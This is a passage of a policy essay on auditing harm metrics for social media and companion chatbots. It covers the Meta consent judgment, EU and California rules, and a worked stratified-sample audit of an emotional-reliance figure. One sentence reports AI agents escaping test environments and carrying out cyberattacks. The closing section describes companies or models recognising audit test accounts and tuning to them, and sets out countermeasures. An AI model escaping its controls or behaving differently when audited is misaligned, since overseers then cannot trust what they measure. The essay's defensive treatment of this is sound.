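Béjar wants regulators to require regular surveys of teenagers and make companies publish the results. A California law that took effect in January 2026 is a small step in this direction. It requires operators of companion chatbots to use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts and, from July 2027, to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. The law covers suicide much better than reliance or delusion. Any such duty also gives companies a reason to choose the least revealing measure that complies, so a regulator would have to specify the question asked and the denominator used.

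Protection for good-faith research would be more useful if it depended on what the company did next. American evidence rules already treat repairs similarly. If a shop mends a loose stair after a customer falls, the customer generally can't use the repair to prove negligence, since otherwise owners might leave stairs broken. Federal law also privileges certain analyses that hospitals make of their own mistakes, but courts can still obtain the patients' medical records.

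A chatbot law could combine these ideas by shielding staff's candid discussion of a study if the company published the main results within six months and acted on them. Courts would keep access to the raw counts and conversations. The shield would make honest research less frightening for staff, but it would also hide some evidence, including messages like Stewart's that show who objected and who overruled them. Lawmakers should therefore exclude launch decisions from it.

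Whistleblower protection doesn't address unmeasured harm, because an employee can only reveal what somebody already knows. Haugen's leak mattered because Facebook had done the research. California's 2025 law on advanced AI protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks, but it defines a catastrophe as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A hundred separate suicides linked to how one model talks to users would not qualify. General employment law protects people who report that their employer is breaking the law, which is little help if failing to count a harm is legal. Contracts can also silence people. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing staff with the loss of vested shares if they criticised the company.

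A better law would protect employees who tell a regulator that their company has stopped a study or narrowed a definition to hide a harm. Some of those reports would be mistaken, since companies also end studies when the method is bad or the money runs out. The regulator would therefore need to see the company's reasons.

### An owner, a record and a bonus

A company can fix part of this without a new law by giving each guardrail metric a named owner, with a budget for measuring it and the authority to delay a launch. The owner should not also run growth. For emotional reliance, it might be a clinical director who reports to the chief executive and can go straight to the board's safety committee. Ofcom's codes already recommend naming someone accountable to the most senior governing body for safety duties. A title alone would achieve little. Clegg was among the most senior people at Meta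 and still could not get the 45 staff he requested.

An owner with a veto may become too cautious, because the owner is blamed for a bad launch but doesn't bear the financial loss from a late one. The chief executive should therefore be able to overrule a veto, in writing and with reasons the board will see.

Those reasons belong in a launch record, which staff write before the release and cannot edit afterwards. It should list the versions tested, the result and margin for each guardrail, the harms that nobody measured, any objections, and the name of the person who approved the launch. For the flattering GPT-4o, the entry for sycophancy would have been "not measured; testers uneasy". A manager might have launched anyway, but would have had to sign a record containing that entry. Lawyers may dislike such records because courts can demand them, but a record also protects a manager who made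 a reasonable decision with the evidence available. It would also spare employees from creating their own record by email, as Stewart did.

Pay is harder to get right. Béjar testified that once Meta sets a metric, employees have concrete incentives to move it. If a product manager's bonus depends only on daily users, a guardrail owner will have to argue for the guardrail again at every launch. Paying people for a lower harm rate would encourage them to game it. It is safer to pay for measurement work, such as finishing a six-month holdout on time, and to withhold part of a bonus from anyone who bypasses a guardrail without a written exception. Microsoft began tying part of its senior executives' pay to security milestones in 2024, after serious breaches. Deferring part of the bonus for a year would also help, because managers who have already collected it have less reason to look for harms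 that appear slowly.

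## How harm metrics can be audited

A company's own staff write its launch records and calculate the figures in them, so parents, regulators and courts need a way to check both. An auditor can ask four independent questions about a harm figure: whether the company calculated it as stated, whether the data is complete, whether the definition captures the harm, and whether the company acted on the result.

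### Correct sums and missing data

In September 2021 Facebook admitted that a dataset it had given to academics studying misinformation left out about half of its American users. Facebook had told the academics that the data covered everyone, but it included only people who had interacted with political pages often enough for the company to infer their leanings. Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, found the gap by comparing the data with a report Facebook had published on its most viewed posts. Recalculating the figures from the dataset would not have exposed the error, because they were correct for the users it included.

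Records can also be deleted before an auditor sees them. Two of the former Meta researchers who told Congress about halted virtual reality studies also described an interview in Germany about sexual harm to a child under 13. Sattizahn (2025) wrote to senators that Meta erased the evidence because it was "too risky". In a statement quoted by Savage (2025), the other researcher, Meta neither confirmed nor disputed this, but said such a deletion would have been meant to comply with American and European privacy law. Sattizahn replied that the team had not interviewed the child or collected identifying details, and that the mother had consented.

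An auditor who sees only the surviving files can't settle that dispute. A company could make such disputes easier to resolve by logging what research data it deletes, when, why and who approved it. An auditor could read the log without seeing anything about the child.

### EY's assessment of Meta's figures

Facebook promised an outside audit of its enforcement figures in 2020, after an advertising boycott over hate speech. It hired EY, one of the four largest accounting firms, to examine the figures for the last quarter of 2021. Meta published the result in May 2022. EY concluded that the company had calculated the metrics fairly by its stated criteria and that its internal controls were well designed and working.

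The figures EY assessed included prevalence, the share of content views that show rule-breaking content. EY's work gives good assurance that the figures were calculated correctly and some assurance that they are complete, since controls over sampling help prevent views from being left out. But EY judged the figures against Meta's own criteria, so it did not have to decide whether counting views of rule-breaking content is a good way to measure bullying. Instagram's survey of bad experiences had already given reason to doubt that it is. EY also did not assess whether executives acted when a figure rose.

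EY did what Meta hired it to do. Accountants can establish whether a number follows from a stated method, but psychologists and users are better placed to judge the method. A group of academics who reviewed the same metrics for Facebook in 2019 went slightly further than EY, recommending that the company compare its reviewers' decisions with users' reading of the rules. A clean audit can make a poor definition more misleading, because readers may think the auditor has vouched for the app's safety when it has only checked the calculations.

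### The August 2026 consent judgment

Meta's next auditor will have much more power. On 26 August 2026 a federal judge in Oakland signed a consent judgment, a court-enforceable settlement, between Meta and most American states, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). Meta admitted no wrongdoing. The company's obligations cover Facebook and Instagram and expire after ten years, according to Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, in *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (2026).

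Meta must regularly evaluate how common harmful experiences are among teenagers and do research with users. Meta describes the evaluation as a continuation of its existing work, but a count of experiences could differ greatly from the figures EY assessed. A teenager who receives an unwanted sexual message has had a harmful experience even if only one person views the message and it breaks no rule. Whether Meta's figure includes that message will depend on the definition of a harmful experience.

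Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general's offices must agree on the auditor, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). The auditor can question staff and see "raw data; aggregated data; information; internal documents and communications". The judgment also protects staff, which matters because an auditor can ask for an unpublished study only after learning that it exists. Legally privileged material is exempt, so the auditor may not see research that a company's lawyers commission.

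The auditor will write five reports and can take concerns directly to the states' committee. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must draw up a corrective plan. The full reports are confidential, but the public will get a summary. *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal* (Swift, 2026) reports that Meta whistleblowers and others see the auditor as key to the deal, though nobody thinks the provision is perfect. The court order New Mexico won earlier that month did not include an auditor.

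### What the judgment leaves out

The auditor checks whether Meta has made the changes it agreed to. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) says these changes "will reduce the risk of harm", but the audit doesn't test that prediction. Meta could satisfy the auditor by hiding like counts from every teenager as required, even if this didn't make anyone feel better.

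Meta can ignore the recommendations unless the auditor finds a material weakness. Its public claims about safety also fall outside the audit, so it could publish another reassuring figure next year that the auditor hasn't checked. This gap is strange because Calvert lists deceptive statements about risk among the states' three main allegations. OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026) reports that Béjar testified at the trial that the settlement ended. He said Meta's internal studies had found much higher rates of harmful experiences among young users than the company acknowledged.

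The judgment is much more exact about age checks. After two years, Meta's in-house methods must wrongly pass as adults no more than 10 percent of 16- and 17-year-olds and 5 percent of those aged 13 to 15. But these error rates exclude "method circumvention", so a 14-year-old who gets through a face scan by using an older sister's face apparently doesn't count as an error, although Meta has a separate duty to discourage such tricks. The error rates therefore don't measure how many 14-year-olds have adult accounts.

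Meta must measure the rate of harmful experiences but doesn't have to keep it below a similar limit. Béjar told Bansal and Hendrix that the states should have imposed "effectiveness obligations", which would require Meta's changes to produce substantially better results than its past ones. He also said that the level of harm "must be independently measured" and reflect what young people experience. An auditor with access to raw data can provide some of that independence, but Meta will still collect most of the data. A survey run by someone other than Meta would better address his concern.

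Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, welcomed independent checking but objected to the confidentiality. Parents won't see the actual data, so they can't decide whether, for example, the risk of contact with malicious adults is acceptable. Matthew Lawrence, a law professor at Emory University, complained in *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement* (Hendrix, 2026) that the deal has "no real disclosure of harm". He had spent only an hour with the document, and he also thought it provided for no monitoring of internal data, which is inconsistent with the auditor's powers. His point about disclosure is stronger, because the public will have to rely on a summary.

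The settlement also ended a trial that was making internal documents public. Holly Grosshans of Common Sense Media, quoted in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026), welcomed "at least some independent oversight" but would have preferred the trial to continue so that the public could hear more evidence. The evidence from a trial may be years old. An auditor can see what the company knows now but has to keep most of it secret. Regularly publishing the main rates, with their definitions, would make current information public.

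The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objects to the monitoring itself. EFF (2026) points out that Meta will have to track teenagers' activity to calculate prevalence, monitor their messages for suspicious accounts and supply data to the auditor. The settlement doesn't stop the attorneys general from seeking this data for their own investigations. Meta already logs what people do on its apps, so much of the data would exist anyway. But a teenager who searches for information about abortion has good reason to care who can obtain those logs. The states could have promised not to use audit data against users.

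### Audits and data access in Europe

The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms and search engines to pay an independent firm for a yearly audit of their compliance, including with the duty to assess risks to users' mental wellbeing. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments or negative. If it isn't fully positive, the auditor recommends changes, and the company has a month to adopt them or explain in writing why it won't. The company must publish the audit, without confidential details, within three months of receiving it. The first audits came out in late 2024, including EY's audit of Meta.

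Anyone can read these audits, unlike the full US reports on Meta. But the Act sets no standard measure of mental wellbeing, so an auditor can conclude that a company assessed the risk diligently without finding out how many users are harmed. Two platforms could also both receive positive opinions even though their assessments can't be compared.

An audit that only checks whether a safeguard exists can also miss that almost nobody uses it. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined EU risk assessments alongside documents from American lawsuits against Meta and TikTok. Internal Meta data from the lawsuits showed adoption rates below 2 percent for some safety tools, and fewer than 1 percent of young American users had enrolled in parental supervision. For every safeguard a company lists, an auditor should ask what share of the people it is meant for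 have it switched on.

Since October 2025, outside researchers have also been able to apply through a national regulator for internal company data that they need to study serious risks in the EU. To be approved, they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. A company can object that access would endanger its security or trade secrets, but it has to suggest an alternative. Companies must also let researchers use public data on their platforms. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing this access.

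Researchers can question a definition of harm that a compliance auditor would accept. For example, a psychiatrist could ask a platform for its internal survey results on sleep and compare them with the harms the company chose to list.

The Act only partly covers chatbots. A chatbot built into a designated platform falls under that platform's duties. In January 2026 the Commission began investigating whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding the chatbot Grok to its service. A stand-alone chatbot needs its own designation. ChatGPT's search feature has enough users to qualify, but an audit limited to search might never cover a conversation about loneliness. Most companion apps are too small to be designated. Character.AI had about 20 million monthly users worldwide in 2025, less than half the number of EU users the Act requires for designation.

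### What American law makes chatbot companies disclose

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and excludes, for example, customer service bots. From July 2027, operators must report their number of crisis referrals each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. They must also describe their protocols for responding to users' suicidal thoughts and for preventing the chatbot from engaging in talk of suicide. The office will publish the data.

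The count of referrals has no denominator. If two operators each report 10,000 referrals, but one has a million users and the other has 100 million, their referral rates differ by a factor of 100. An increase in the count might mean that more users are suicidal, that the service has grown, or that its classifier has become more sensitive.

The law limits the report to the listed items, so the office can't use it to collect the missing user numbers. Operators must also measure suicidal thoughts but don't have to report the results. An earlier version of the bill required regular third-party audits, but legislators removed that requirement before passing it. People injured by a violation can sue, so a court may eventually examine an operator's figures, but only after someone has been harmed.

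The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, can order companies to explain their practices without suspecting them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Character.AI's owner and Snap, to explain how they make money from engagement with their companion chatbots, how they approve characters, and how they measure and monitor negative effects before and after launch, particularly on children.

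The orders show the regulator which harms a company measures, but an audit also requires someone to compare the company's written answers with the raw data. The process can also be slow. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. A chatbot company would have replaced its model several times in that period.

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed a separate investigation, opened that summer, of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks to consumers. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* links it to wider concerns about AI safety, including incidents in which AI agents escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks, so it may have little to do with emotional reliance. Its findings could still have more force than a study's, because an investigation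 can lead to a lawsuit.

More laws may follow. Ambrose counted nearly 100 state chatbot bills by August 2026 and warns that a patchwork of state laws would be hard to comply with and would do little for children. Inconsistent definitions would also complicate audits. If ten states each defined emotional reliance differently, companies would calculate ten rates, and readers would struggle to compare them.

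In January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media, one of its critics, jointly proposed a California ballot measure that included independent audits of chatbots' safety for children, with the results going to the state attorney general. Anyone drafting such a law has to decide what the auditor will do.

### An audit of one figure, step by step

Suppose a company reports that 0.12 percent of its 10 million weekly adult users show signs of emotional reliance, and an auditor wants to know whether that is true.

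The auditor fixes the definition of the harm before seeing any data. For example, a user might count as emotionally reliant if their messages that week show they lost sleep, missed work or turned down company to keep talking to the chatbot. Someone who calls the chatbot a best friend but also mentions going out to dinner with friends would not count. The auditor writes down borderline examples like this one and specifies the languages, devices and account types the figure covers. The definition should also cover how to treat deleted conversations, because people in trouble sometimes delete their history. The company can comment on the definition but can't change it once sampling starts.

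Next, the auditor draws a stratified sample, dividing users into groups and sampling each one separately. A simple random sample of 6,000 users would contain only about seven cases if the company's figure is right. The auditor groups users by the score the company's classifier gives them. Here the classifier flags the top 1 percent, and the auditor treats the next 4 percent as near misses. The auditor must also sample from the remaining 95 percent to find people the classifier missed altogether.

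Clinicians then read each sampled person's conversations from that week without knowing which group the person came from or whether the company's classifier flagged anything. If they knew, they might look harder for problems in the flagged conversations and skim the rest. At least two clinicians label each case independently, and a third settles disagreements. The auditor can also include some conversations twice to check whether the same clinician labels them the same way. The published report should include the agreement rate and the range of results from stricter and looser readings.

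To estimate the true rate, the auditor multiplies each group's share of users by the share of confirmed cases in its sample, and adds up the results:

true rate = (0.01 × 120 ÷ 1,000) + (0.04 × 10 ÷ 2,000) + (0.95 × 1 ÷ 3,000) = 0.0017

| Group | Share of all users | Users sampled | Cases confirmed | Contribution to the rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1% | 1,000 | 120 | 0.120 |
| Near misses | 4% | 2,000 | 10 | 0.020 |
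| Everyone else | 95% | 3,000 | 1 | 0.032 |

The estimate is about 0.17 percent, or 17,000 people a week, compared with the 12,000 the company reported. The company counted its confirmed flags correctly but left out everyone its classifier missed. The usual correction for classifier errors would have required an estimate of how many cases the classifier misses, which this sample provides.

Finding only one case among the 3,000 other users makes the estimate very uncertain. The true rate in that group could be nearly six times the observed rate, which would bring the overall rate to about 0.32 percent. If the auditor sampled 30,000 of these users and found ten cases, the range for the overall rate would narrow to roughly 0.14 to 0.20 percent. Reviewing each of them once, at five minutes per user, would take 2,500 hours. Trained readers could do most of this work and pass doubtful cases to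 clinicians.

The auditor also runs test accounts on the live product. Testers open them on ordinary phones and use them for several weeks, following scripts based on real cases, some of which meet the definition. They check how the chatbot replies and whether promised safeguards appear. Common Sense Media found missing parental alerts in ChatGPT for Teens this way. Test accounts can also reveal gaps in the data. If testers ran 200 accounts and only 180 appear in the company's files, something has removed the other 20. The auditor must exclude the test accounts before estimating the rate.

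The scripts need checking as well. In this example, the classifier flags about 70 percent of the real cases. If it catches nearly all the scripted ones, the scripts are probably too obvious, and good results on them are weak evidence that the product treats real users well.

Finally, a polling firm surveys a panel it has recruited itself, including former users of the chatbot. It asks about sleep, work and time with other people, and whether the chatbot has affected them. If a problem affects 2 percent of users, the firm needs about 3,000 users to answer to measure it within half a percentage point. With permission, it can link the answers to people's conversations. If 2 percent report neglecting friends or work because of the chatbot, but only 0.17 percent show signs of this in their conversations, the company's metric misses much of the harm. Some of the gap may also come from mistaken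 answers or from the survey covering a longer period, so the firm should ask about the same week the conversations cover.

After the auditor reports, somebody has to check what the company did in response. The auditor could return six months later to review the launch records, see who received the corrected figure, and ask which decisions it changed. If the company left the product unchanged, it should have a written reason.

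### Privacy

EFF's objection applies even more strongly to this audit than to Meta's, because clinicians would be reading people's most private conversations. Asking for consent would respect users, but the audit could miss some of the people it is most important to count, such as those who believe the company is spying on them.

A compromise is to tell all users clearly that an auditor may read a small random sample of conversations, and let them opt out. The auditor would report how many opted out and use the independent panel to estimate how they differ from other users. Software can remove names and addresses before clinicians see the text, though a detailed life story may still identify someone. Clinicians should work on the company's secure systems and take away only counts. The law should bar police, advertisers and the company's growth teams from using the clinicians' labels.

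If conversations are anonymous, a clinician who reads a message from someone who may be about to kill themselves can't identify that person to get them help. The auditor needs a procedure for this before the reading begins. One option is for a separate crisis team at the company to hold the key that links conversations to accounts, so that it can offer help without telling the clinician who the person is. But the conversations may be weeks old when the clinician reads them, and users should know that the auditor can't replace an emergency service.

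### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on a company for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three colleagues changed this for a random group of factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

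Chatbot companies could pay into a similar fund and let a regulator assign the auditors. EU law restricts the other work an audit firm can do for a company and bars the firm from auditing it for more than ten years in a row, but the company still chooses and pays the firm. The states must approve Meta's auditor, so Meta can't choose one alone.

Auditors of a harm metric need clinical expertise, and many of the available experts have ties to the industry. OpenAI alone has consulted more than 170 clinicians about ChatGPT's replies. Excluding everyone with such ties would waste useful experience, but a clinician who helped write a company's guidelines should not grade its model's replies.

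### Tuning to the audit

Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise laboratory emissions tests and pollute less during them. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose this by measuring emissions on the road. A chatbot company could cheat in a similar way by identifying test accounts, but a model can also become tuned to an audit by accident. If engineers train the model on last year's audit scripts because they are good examples of difficult conversations, it may improve more on those scripts than with real users.

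Auditors can write new scripts each year and keep some of them secret. They can wait until a week has ended before choosing it for the sample of real conversations, so that the company can't deploy a more careful model for the audit. This only works if the company keeps conversations until auditors have drawn the sample. A month might be long enough, and a short fixed limit on retention would reduce the privacy risk.

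Changing the whole definition every year would make trends impossible to follow. An auditor could keep the main definition fixed, add a few new questions each time, and compare the audited rate with the panel's answers. If the rate halves over two years but panel members report losing as much sleep and seeing their friends as rarely as before, the company has probably tuned its product to the audit.
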